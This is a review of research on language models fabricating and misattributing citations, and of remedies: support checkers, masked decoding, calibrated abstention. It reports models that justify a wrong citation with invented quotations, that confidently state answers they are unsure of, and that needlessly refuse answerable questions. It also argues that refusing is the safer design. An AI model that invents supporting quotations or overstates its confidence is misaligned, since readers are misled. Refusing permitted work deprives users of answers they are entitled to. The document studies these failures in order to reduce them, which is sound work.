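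GPT-4 with web search did best, but its sources failed to support 30.6% of its statements. The figure was 57.8% for GPT-4 without search and 85.7% for Gemini Pro, the worst model. Only 54.3% of the answers from GPT-4 with search were fully supported. Its answers averaged about six statements, so if unsupported statements were spread at random, about 11% (0.694⁶) of the answers would have been fully supported. The unsupported statements were therefore concentrated in certain answers, including the fifth or more that listed no sources. Answers to questions based on Reddit were much harder to support than answers to those based on the Mayo Clinic's pages.

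Three doctors checked GPT-4's judgements of whether the source supported the statement in 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors on 88.0% of the pairs, while any two doctors agreed on 85.2% on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 with search had written and the GPT-4 judge had marked as unsupported. They confirmed that 105 were unsupported. This review covered only flagged statements, so it doesn't measure how many unsupported ones the judge missed.

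### HalluHard

The models in the SourceCheckup preprint are long out of date. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on models from 2025, with difficult questions on law, medicine, research and programming. Each conversation had three rounds, and the model had to cite sources for its factual claims. In every field except programming, a judge built on GPT-5-mini looked up the cited sources and could read full web pages and PDFs as well as search snippets.

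The judge gave separate verdicts on whether the reference was sound and whether its content supported the claim. One model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". Under the paper's criteria, the answers should not change over time.

The table shows how often claims failed each test on the research questions.

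| Model | Web search | Faulty reference | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the faulty references but left many unsupported claims. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's overall failure rate was slightly higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%). Opus 4.5 did better on research questions, perhaps partly because it cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open. Fan and colleagues chose hard questions, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Newer models may also do better.

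### Wrong pages and altered holdings

Verma tested whether models could tell if a cited legal source supports the statement it is cited for. He took real citations from US court opinions and briefs and altered some of them, either substituting an unrelated case or changing only the page number. The model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page.

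The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives results for four of the configurations on court opinions. The stricter prompt included instructions to confirm that any quoted words were on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged, stricter prompt |
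|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

The stricter prompt caught more errors but also produced more false alarms. In an opinion with 30 sound citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro would wrongly flag about four of them under this prompt.

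The explanations that models give can be false too. In one example, an opinion quoted a case as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but Verma had changed the cited page to one about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that was not on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation described an express statement that was not there. A lawyer who read only these explanations would probably have believed them.

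Most of these altered citations came with a quotation. The quoted words were missing from the cited page in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted. Simple quotation matching would have flagged these, so it makes sense to run that first and use a model only for what remains.

A wrong page number is often a minor error, because the right passage may be elsewhere in the same case, but misstating the holding is more serious. Liu and colleagues included altered holdings and false model-written summaries in their test. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of these and Opus 4.8 caught 66.4%. But across all types of error, only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged were wrong, compared with 76.1% for Opus 4.8. Both shares would be lower for ordinary briefs, because more than half the excerpts in the benchmark contained an error.

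### Missing text and partial support

A checker can't always get the full text. Some court opinions are available only on Westlaw or Lexis, and a medical checker may have only the abstract. In *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for example, annotators judged medical claims from titles and abstracts alone. An abstract can be enough to confirm a claim, but a result missing from the abstract may still appear in a table in the full paper. The abstract may also omit an age limit that would show the claim is too broad. A checker with only the abstract should therefore say so and avoid calling the claim unsupported.

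Claims that combine several sources need a different procedure. SourceCheckup accepts a statement only if a single source backs it, so it would reject the comparison of Sweden with Norway. Giving the judge all the cited passages together would solve that problem, but it would also make it easier for a model to combine findings that don't belong together, such as a death rate from one trial and a patient group from another, and produce a result that neither trial found.

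### Dicta and weak evidence

A passage can support a statement and still be the wrong authority for it. Courts often make remarks that are not necessary to their decision, known as dicta, which later courts need not follow. Suppose a court throws out a contract because nobody signed it, and adds that its terms were unfair anyway. A brief might cite the case as holding that such terms are unfair. The page contains almost exactly those words, so a support check would probably pass the citation. Finding the error requires working out what the court had to decide, and the cited page may not show that.

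Verma ran a small test of a related problem, replacing the cited case with one that it had criticised or had declined to follow because the facts differed. With the ordinary prompt, models caught between 68% and 100% of these swaps. His figures mostly indicate that such errors are easier to detect than wrong page numbers, although he suggests they may be harder. Each set had fewer than 40 examples, and none tested dicta directly.

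Similarly, in medicine, a small or outdated study can support a sentence but be a poor basis for treatment. *When fluency outpaces provenance* therefore separates whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate, which depends on its study design, age and patient group.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge model may have learned the same false claim as the model that wrote the answer, and may accept it even if the source does not support it. Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was biased towards its own answers. It agreed with the doctors on 88% of pairs from GPT-4 and 89% of 100 pairs from Claude 2.1. The similar rates are some evidence against favouritism, but the test would not reveal mistakes that both models had learned from similar training data.

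Two answers that agree with each other can both be wrong. Liu and colleagues reused 300 summaries of court holdings from the 2024 study *Large Legal Fictions*. That study had labelled 115 of them sound, based on whether two answers from the same model were consistent. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw and could confirm only 42, so at least 73 of the 115 had the wrong label. A second model's approval is therefore weak evidence unless that model has compared the claim with the source.

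### How high a score can go

Experts also disagree about whether a source supports a claim, which limits how well any checker can score. Suppose each of the doctors in the SourceCheckup study was right with probability *a*, and they made mistakes independently. Two of them would then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 85.2% gives a value for *a* of about 0.92. A perfect checker would match any one doctor only 92% of the time, and the majority of three about 98% of the time. A fourth doctor would match that majority about 90% of the time, so GPT-4's 88.0% is close to what another doctor would score but well below the 98% for a perfect checker. Comparing 88.0% with the doctors' 85.2% overstates GPT-4's performance, because a majority verdict has fewer mistakes than one doctor's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 84.7% of the time on average, about as often as they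 agreed with each other.

This calculation assumes that every pair has a single right answer, but some don't. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a claim that four treatments reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress cites a source that covers only two of them. Their model classified this as partial agreement, while the benchmark's label was neutral, and both labels are defensible.

Three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 claims for Jin and colleagues on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each claim. The three annotators' original ratings matched the final labels for only 54, 57 and 69 claims, respectively. Merging the scale into three categories raised the matches to 73, 75 and 78, so some of the disagreement was only about degree.

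Leading models, including GPT-5, got between 72% and 74% of verdicts right on a benchmark of 14,274 pairs. Jin and colleagues, who assembled the benchmark, attribute the similar scores partly to ambiguous claims and faulty labels. Past a certain point, a higher score may therefore only mean that a checker has learned the annotators' habits.

Checks of claims against research papers could still improve. Fan and colleagues had two people check more than 120 claims against their sources, and the two agreed on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. HalluHard's judge matched their consensus 87.9% of the time. The human checking took about ten hours, or roughly five minutes a claim, more time than most readers will spend on a disputed verdict.

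## Constrained decoding of citations and quotations

Constrained decoding prevents some errors while the model is writing, whereas citation checkers and support checks look for errors in finished text. It blocks every token that would lead outside a permitted set, such as the names of real cases. This guarantees only that a citation is in the set, and the model may still choose the wrong one.

### Masking tokens with a prefix tree

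The software stores the permitted names in a prefix tree, where names that begin alike share a path and split where they differ. At each step it looks up which tokens can continue the current path, sets the probability of all others to zero (masking), and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

new p(t) = p(t) / Σ p(v), for permitted t, with the sum over all permitted tokens v

Suppose an index holds three cases: *Halden v. Port Authority*, *Halden v. Ridley Hospital* and *Mercer v. Ridley Hospital*. A user asks for a case on hospital records. The cases and the probabilities below are invented for this example, and each party's name counts as one token.

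| Text so far | Next piece | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Halden | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Nothing | Mercer | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Nothing | Any other name | 0.20 | 0 |
| Halden v. | Port Authority | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Halden v. | Ridley Hospital | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Halden v. | Ormond Clinic, or another unlisted name | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mercer v. | Ridley Hospital | 0.80 | 1 |
| Mercer v. | Any other name | 0.20 | 0 |

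The mask prevents the model from writing the nonexistent *Halden v. Ormond Clinic*, but the most likely output is now *Halden v. Port Authority*, with a probability of 0.625 × 0.80 = 0.50. Without the mask, the model gave that full name a probability of only 0.04 (0.50 × 0.08) and gave *Mercer v. Ridley Hospital* 0.24, six times as much. The model starts with "Halden" because of an ending that the mask then blocks, and it can't go back to change the start.

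Even a better model might have this problem. In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal model that knows how relevant every possible document is, and restrict its output to a random subset of those documents. They prove that its step-by-step probabilities have a minimum error, because they don't account for what the mask will block later. This minimum grows as the subset shrinks and as relevance concentrates on fewer documents. A model trained on the subset would not have this problem.

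Beam search can help by keeping several partial names and comparing their scores. In the example, a search that kept both "Halden" and "Mercer" and compared the original probabilities would choose *Mercer*. If it compared the rescaled probabilities, it would still choose *Port Authority*.

*ChopChop* (2025), a general framework for constrained decoding, distinguishes soundness, which means that a method produces only permitted outputs, from completeness, which means that it can produce every permitted output. A sound method that permits only citations from an index prevents fabricated citations as long as every entry in the index is real. Neither property ensures that a citation is relevant to the claim it accompanies.

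### Generating identifiers from an index

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) describes GENRE, the best-known early system, which was designed to identify the Wikipedia article that a name in a text refers to. GENRE generates the article's title using a prefix tree of about six million titles, which takes up about 600 megabytes. Across six datasets, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.6 without constraints, 85.1 with constraints but no shortlist of candidates, and 88.8 with both. De Cao and colleagues also found that masking worked better without rescaling, as the *Mercer* example would suggest.

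*GRAFT* (2026) generates identifiers for scientific papers, using beam search with 50 partial identifiers. Several papers can share an identifier, so a valid one may not identify a single paper. *LegalSearchLM* (2025) generates passages of case law. It uses an FM-index, a compressed index that can find which tokens follow a given string anywhere in the collection, so every passage it generates appears in at least one case in the collection. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) alternates passages constrained in this way with unconstrained text.

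### Choosing a numbered passage

When the model cites retrieved passages by number and software fills in the references, the mask only has to block numbers that match no passage. citeformer's *Guarantees* describes an open-source library that works this way. In a test, its developers told the model to cite sources 7 and 8 when there were only six. The model cited the nonexistent sources when run without the library, but could not do so with it.

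*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) labels documents with pairs of letters, from AA to JJ, and works out each sentence's sources from the scores the model gives these labels. Each label is a single token, so the system can choose a whole label at once instead of piece by piece.

Software can also format the reference. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), a model fills in fields such as the case name, volume and page, and a program applies the abbreviations that American legal citation requires. This was more accurate than putting the rules in the prompt. The program doesn't correct wrong fields, so a citation system should take them from a database record where it can.

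### Copying a quotation by its location

A mask can also protect a quotation by allowing only tokens that continue a passage in the source. In a simpler method, the model gives a location, such as a sentence number, and software copies the words, so the model can't change them. If the model can point only to whole sentences, it also can't use an ellipsis to remove the "not" from "Early surgery did not shorten hospital stays".

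*Deterministic Quoting*, by mattyyeung, describes an early version that gives each passage a reference string. The model writes the string and a quotation, and the software replaces the quotation with the stored text. In a test with 60 questions, the quoted passage was relevant 92% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary retrieval system. Errors in the surrounding prose fell from 12% to 2%. The sample was small and private, and the developers ran the test themselves.

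### What commercial interfaces guarantee

The main providers return citations as structured data alongside the answer, but only Anthropic's format includes the cited passage.

| Interface | What the citation identifies | Includes the cited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Citations | A range of characters, pages or blocks in a supplied document | Yes |
| Google, search grounding | A web page's address and title | No |
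| OpenAI, web search | A web page's address and title | No |
| OpenAI, file search | A file's ID and name | No |

*Citations*, a page in Anthropic's API documentation, describes a feature in which software splits documents into sentences, the model cites them in a standard format, and software extracts the quoted text. According to an earlier version of the page, the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This rules out citations to documents the user never supplied and quotations in the citation field that are not in the document, but it does not guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. Anthropic says that in its own evaluations the feature was significantly more likely than prompting to cite the most relevant quotes, but gives no figures.

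The feature doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation either. Anthropic tells developers who extract several facts from a document to check that each one has a value and at least one citation. A scanned PDF with no extractable text can't be cited. Anthropic does not document whether the system masks tokens or discards invalid pointers.

In Google's format, a citation links a stretch of the answer, marked by start and end positions, to a web address. OpenAI's format does the same for web pages, but for files it gives the point in the answer where the citation belongs. These fields identify the credited source but not the passage within it, so a reader who doubts a sentence may have to search a whole page or file.

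### Effects on validity, answers and speed

Language models often fail to copy text exactly even when it is in the prompt. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to reproduce passages from contracts, research papers and code, as well as random strings. On average, 51.9% of the outputs matched the target exactly. Some of the rest changed a character or word in the middle, and others ran past the end of the passage. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of three larger models, got only 56.0% of the contract passages right.

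CopyGen proposes a stretch of source text and has the model check it token by token. It also corrects the model's scores where it is unclear whether to continue. CopyGen raised the rate of exact matches to 70.3% and increased speed from 59 to 901 tokens per second. It was about six times as fast as ordinary decoding in two widely used systems for running models efficiently.

A simpler mask that allowed only text consistent with the source did not help. It averaged 51.6%, and it scored zero on contracts because the answer had to place the clauses inside a structured data format. It also gave no signal for where a quotation should start or stop. Training the three models on the contract task without CopyGen raised their average from 13.7% to 95.0%, so many of the original errors were probably in choosing the clause or formatting the answer rather than in copying.

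*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to make a model give a document identifier and an exact quotation after each claim. The first relied on the prompt alone. The second used a mask that permitted only valid identifiers and text from the documents. The third let the model write freely, then replaced each near-match with the most similar passage in the cited document. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the quotations matched the reference evidence.

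| Model | Questions | Prompt only | Mask | Matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | General (ASQA) | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Biomedical (BioASQ) | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 fields (ExpertQA) | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | General (ASQA) | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Biomedical (BioASQ) | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 fields (ExpertQA) | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

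The mask helped in five of the six comparisons, but matching afterwards did better in all six. A model that changes one word may still have found the right passage, and matching can repair the quotation. If the model fails to follow the structure, the mask makes it start the whole answer again.

The mask had mixed effects on answer scores. On the biomedical questions, scores rose from 42.2 to 52.3 for short factual answers but fell from 81.8 to 63.9 for yes/no answers. On the general questions, they fell from 26.7 to 12.5. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the fall on yes/no questions because the model often gave no citation when it relied on the prompt alone. That is a fair point about provenance, but a reader who needs the right answer is still worse off.

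How long the mask takes to compute depends on how it is built. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that simple prefix-tree lookups are too slow on the specialised chips that run language models, but in *GRAFT* the lookups take negligible time compared with running the model.

### A real source can be the wrong one

The main objection to constrained decoding is that it can replace a fabricated citation with a real one that does not support the claim. Suppose none of the three cases in the index concerns hospital records. Without the mask, the model has a 71% chance of writing a name that is not in the index, such as *Halden v. Ormond Clinic*, which a lawyer could expose as fake with one search. With the mask, the model will probably cite *Halden v. Port Authority*, which is a real decision, so the lawyer would have to read it to find the error.

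Masking also hides low probabilities that could warn of an error. The model gave the three listed names a combined probability of only 0.29, but rescaling raises the total to 1. The finished citation looks the same as one to which the model gave a high probability.

Systems that can only quote real text can still quote irrelevant passages. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about computational linguistics using only exact extracts from papers. They tested the step that selects the extracts on 100 pairs of a query and a retrieved passage, 53 of which were irrelevant. Their own small model selected nothing in 60 cases, but a version of Mistral Small selected nothing in only 35, so it must have quoted at least 18 irrelevant passages. Even in the small model's extracts, the annotators had marked only about two thirds of the words as relevant.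 The annotators covered only 20 queries and found relevance hard to judge.

Yeginbergen and colleagues have more encouraging results. When GPT-5.4 graded the citations, all three methods got high average scores for supporting the claim. But a model that writes a claim and its quotation together can make them match without answering the question well. The researchers had also removed about 850 questions whose documents contained no explicit evidence, and a forced citation is most likely to be wrong on those questions.

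### Allowing "no source" and checking afterwards

One reply is to add "no source" to the permitted set, but this helps only if the model chooses it in time. If "no source" had a probability of 0.10 at the first step of the example, taken from the 0.20 for other names, the model would choose it 11% of the time after masking and would still cite *Halden v. Port Authority* 44% of the time. Offering "no source" again after "Halden v." might not help much, since Kalai and Vempala observed that models rarely abandon a reference halfway through.

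Other systems apply the rule to the whole answer. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* describes a system that replaces an answer with a refusal if it can't attribute the answer to any document. The system that Yeginbergen and colleagues tested tries up to three more times after a failure, then responds that it cannot answer from the documents. It refused about 40% of the time on the general questions, even after the researchers had removed the unsuitable ones. Refusing is safer than citing an irrelevant passage, but a user who gets so many refusals may switch to a tool that always answers.

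The other approach is to check whether the passage supports the claim once the citation is finished. Pointers make this easier because the checker receives the exact passage. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that, when a citation fails the check, ranks the other supplied passages, proposes the best one as a replacement, and checks it before changing the pointer. On 208 labelled pairs of claims and passages, a small local checker separated good citations from bad about as well as a leading commercial model. If none of the supplied passages supports the claim, this repair can't work, and the system has to delete the claim or mark it as unsupported.

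### Gaps in the index and names in free text

A mask also blocks correct citations to anything missing from the index. Even if the model remembers a famous paper correctly, it has to cite something else when the index lacks that paper. The mask can also block a citation that differs slightly in form from the index entry, for example if the index lists a case only under an abbreviated name.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when the permitted set wrongly excluded valid code, the share of working programs could fall by up to 97%. Constraints that excluded no valid code helped weaker models most and made no difference to a model that made syntax errors only 0.2% of the time without them. If citations follow the same pattern, masking will help less as models fabricate less, but gaps in the index will still cause errors.

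An index can also be out of date. Software can add a new title to GENRE's prefix tree without retraining the model, and *Vectorizing the Trie* notes that a permitted set can leave out items that are too old. But if an index still lists a retracted paper or overruled case as sound, or includes a false entry copied from Google Scholar, the model is permitted to cite it. A warning next to the citation would be better than removing every overruled case, because a brief may need to cite *Plessy* to explain what *Brown* rejected.

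The mask usually covers only the citation field. A model can still write "as the court held in *Halvorsen*" in the surrounding prose, and a reader may trust that sentence more because the citations near it are real. A citation checker could search the prose for names that have no pointer attached. A stricter setting in citeformer requires a citation for every sentence, but it cuts off sentences longer than 240 characters by default and forces the model to cite something even where no source is relevant. Recski and colleagues avoid free text by returning only extracts, so their system could show a reader extracts from one report on waiting times in Sweden and another on Norway but could not write a sentence comparing them.

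## Declining to cite when confidence is low

A system that can cite only real sources will sometimes pick an irrelevant one because it has nothing better. Calibrated abstention lets it leave out any citation whose confidence score is too low. Some requests, such as one for a trial that nobody has run, have no right answer. Kalai and colleagues infer from such cases that no model will be 100% accurate, whatever its size and however well it searches.

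### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Confidence scores for citations are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the references scored 0.7 are correct. Coverage is the share of candidate references that the system shows, and selective risk is the share of those shown that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for showing a reference reduces coverage. It usually reduces selective risk too, if correct references tend to score higher than wrong ones.

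Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 60% of a model's references are right, a score of 0.6 for every one of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which ones are wrong. A score can also separate sound references from invented ones perfectly without being calibrated. If a model gives 0.99 to every sound reference and 0.95 to every invented one, a threshold of 0.9 would accept them all. Recalibration can correct the second kind of score by comparing it with references that people have already checked.

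### When a citation is worth the risk

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

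Suppose a model writes ten references and gives them calibrated confidences of 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The table shows what the reader can expect. The chance that no reference is wrong is calculated on the assumption that errors are independent.

| References shown | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Chance that none is wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
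|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 6.72 | 3.28 | 33% | 0.6% | 3.44 | −22.80 |
| The 7 above 0.5 | 5.82 | 1.18 | 17% | 25% | 4.64 | −4.80 |
| The 3 above 0.9 | 2.87 | 0.13 | 4% | 87% | 2.74 | 1.70 |

The lower threshold does more good than harm, since it removes about two wrong references and only one right one. Raising it to 0.9 removes another four references, about three of them right and one wrong. A lawyer who could be fined for citing a fake case might still prefer the higher threshold, but a student who is starting a literature search and will open every paper anyway probably would not.

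Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for an error should ideally reflect the harm it causes, but that this harm varies too much between uses for that to be practical. They would rather have tests state a confidence threshold, even an arbitrary one. A good model would then give the most useful answer that meets the threshold. For our invented hip-fracture paper, it might name Okafor and Lindqvist but leave out a year it would have to guess.

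Designers also have to define what the system's confidence refers to. If each of five details in a reference has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. A model can also assign high confidence to a paper's existence when the paper does not support the claim.

### Where the score comes from

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training models to answer from supplied documents, averages these probabilities over the answer, which requires no extra prompts or samples. However, likely wording can be false. In the earlier example, the six pieces of the reference "Hip Fracture Surgery at Weekends" had an average probability of 0.475, although the paper does not exist.

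Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests including a few sample answers with confidence levels in the prompt, which can sometimes improve calibration. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer in a new chat, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability it gives to "true". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that small open models nearly always stated very high confidence, and that P(True) was more useful, but only after recalibration.

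A system can also compare repeated answers, as in the authorship test for invented references described earlier. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a typical rule. The model writes one answer with no randomness, then several more with randomness switched on. The system returns the first answer if at least half of the others agree with it, and otherwise abstains. By design, the comparison does not check whether the answers are true, so a mistake that the model makes every time will pass. Generating the extra answers also multiplies the computation needed for each question.

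The last source is a probe of the kind described earlier. A developer would have to train it on labelled citations, because a general truth probe is likely to miss fabricated ones.

Combining several signals does not always add much. The system in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) checks whether repeated answers agree, whether the answer survives rewording the question, and how well citations cover it. Combined with an instruction to abstain, these checks gave 96% to 98% accuracy on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. But the instruction alone had already eliminated hallucinations in two of the three. Its main fault was that those two models refused 10% of the questions they could have answered, and they still did so with the full system.

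### Telling the model the threshold

The simplest way to apply a confidence threshold is to state it in the prompt. Confidence affects whether models abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. But it followed stated thresholds poorly. With a threshold of only 10%, it still abstained on 47% of questions, according to Moon.

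Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on trivia questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The threshold itself had little effect. With the added line, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more.

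Leading models do better but still perform poorly. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tested four of them with stated confidence thresholds, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by refusing every question.

Software can instead apply the threshold after the model has answered. Moon did this on 500 of the questions, using recalibrated P(True). The table compares the results with those from the prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply.

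| Threshold | Prompt: questions answered | Prompt: answers right | Software: questions answered | Software: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The software lets the user trade coverage for fewer errors. These small models knew few of the answers, so a strict threshold left very few responses. The method also needs enough checked answers. For one model, a threshold of 0.75 did worse than refusing everything when Moon recalibrated on 100 questions, and slightly better when Moon used 200.

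### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods choose the threshold from labelled examples so as to keep errors below a set limit. In one version, people check n references that the model has written, and the software picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong references that pass + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the chance that the next reference will be wrong and still pass. If future references resemble the checked ones, the probability that the next one is both wrong and shown is at most α, on average.

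The limit applies to all candidate references, including those the system drops, so the error rate among those shown to readers can be higher. If people check 999 references and the limit is 5%, the threshold may let through up to 49 wrong ones. If only 400 of the 999 pass, about 12% of the references readers see could be wrong. Keeping selective risk below 5% requires a different calculation and a higher threshold. The limit also holds only on average, so a system calibrated on medicine as a whole could do much worse on rare diseases.

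The guarantee weakens when new requests differ from the labelled ones. Moon's experiment with P(True) did not use conformal prediction, but it had the same problem. Moon recalibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and applied them to another, PopQA, which covers famous and obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if it had refused them all. Recalibrating on PopQA and applying the scores to TriviaQA had a milder effect, making the system refuse too often.

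If a developer calibrates a citation system on well-known trials and a doctor asks about a narrow topic, a confidence score of 0.9 may no longer mean 90% accuracy. Publication dates could have a similar effect, since Xu and colleagues found that models fabricated a much larger share of references dated 2025 than of those dated 2000. A threshold set on older papers would then let through too many invented recent ones, unless the scores fell along with the accuracy.

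Changing a model's settings after calibration can raise the error rate above the promised level, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports this for eight small models on four datasets, after changes to the randomness of the output or the precision of the model's stored numbers. A law firm that calibrates a threshold for a commercial chatbot may have no way of knowing when the provider makes such a change.

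Some methods keep adjusting the confidence threshold as feedback shows which answers were wrong. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests them on streams of 30,000 questions that switch from one question set to another. A program can mark trivia answers at once, but checking a citation requires someone to look up the reference or read the source, and an error in a published paper may not come to light for months.

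### Current models on factual questions

The company Artificial Analysis tests whether models abstain on questions from law, health, software and other fields. Its score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is the rule above with t = 0.5. When the test appeared in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

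These models reach similar scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% without a full answer. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Among the questions they answered, Fable 5.1 was wrong about 24% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 7%. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the same answers would give Fable 5.1 a score of about −130, while Gemini 4 Carbon would stay above zero.

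Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it refused to answer. The rate is easy to misread because a model can do well by refusing nearly everything. On an earlier version of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate (1%), though it is a very small model that can't know many of the answers.

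Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. In tests of another model, Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Training models to abstain

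Developers can also reward abstention during training. *CalibraRL* uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its answers receive, to favour right answers and justified refusals over wrong answers and needless refusals. Moon used a simpler method, training OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, on sample decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this inconsistency.

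At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 90%. Training on four thresholds did not fix this, since that model also answered more than 90% with the added sentence. This failure is more worrying because a hurried user could easily type that sentence and switch off the caution without knowing it.

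These results come from one small model, and the same training worked better on another, Qwen2.5-7B. Moon also cites research in which models trained for a single penalty outperformed an external threshold when the penalty was high. A legal tool could use a fixed penalty, since a fake case would seriously harm nearly all its users.

### What is known about citations

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from short factual questions. Citations are harder to score because they have several fields and the source must also support the claim. No published study seems to have set a calibrated threshold for citations in medical summaries or legal briefs and measured both coverage and selective risk.

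The nearest evidence comes from tests that left the decision to decline to the model. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the requests, yet 21% of the references it did give were fabricated. Showing all of those references would be worthwhile only at a threshold below about 0.79, even if every real paper it named were the right one.

Legal tools that often decline to answer can still be unreliable, as Magesh and colleagues found when they tested Ask Practical Law AI in 2024. Telling a model not to fabricate, as Seifi and Seyfi did, does not replace a confidence threshold.

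### Refusing an answer, dropping a citation or marking a claim

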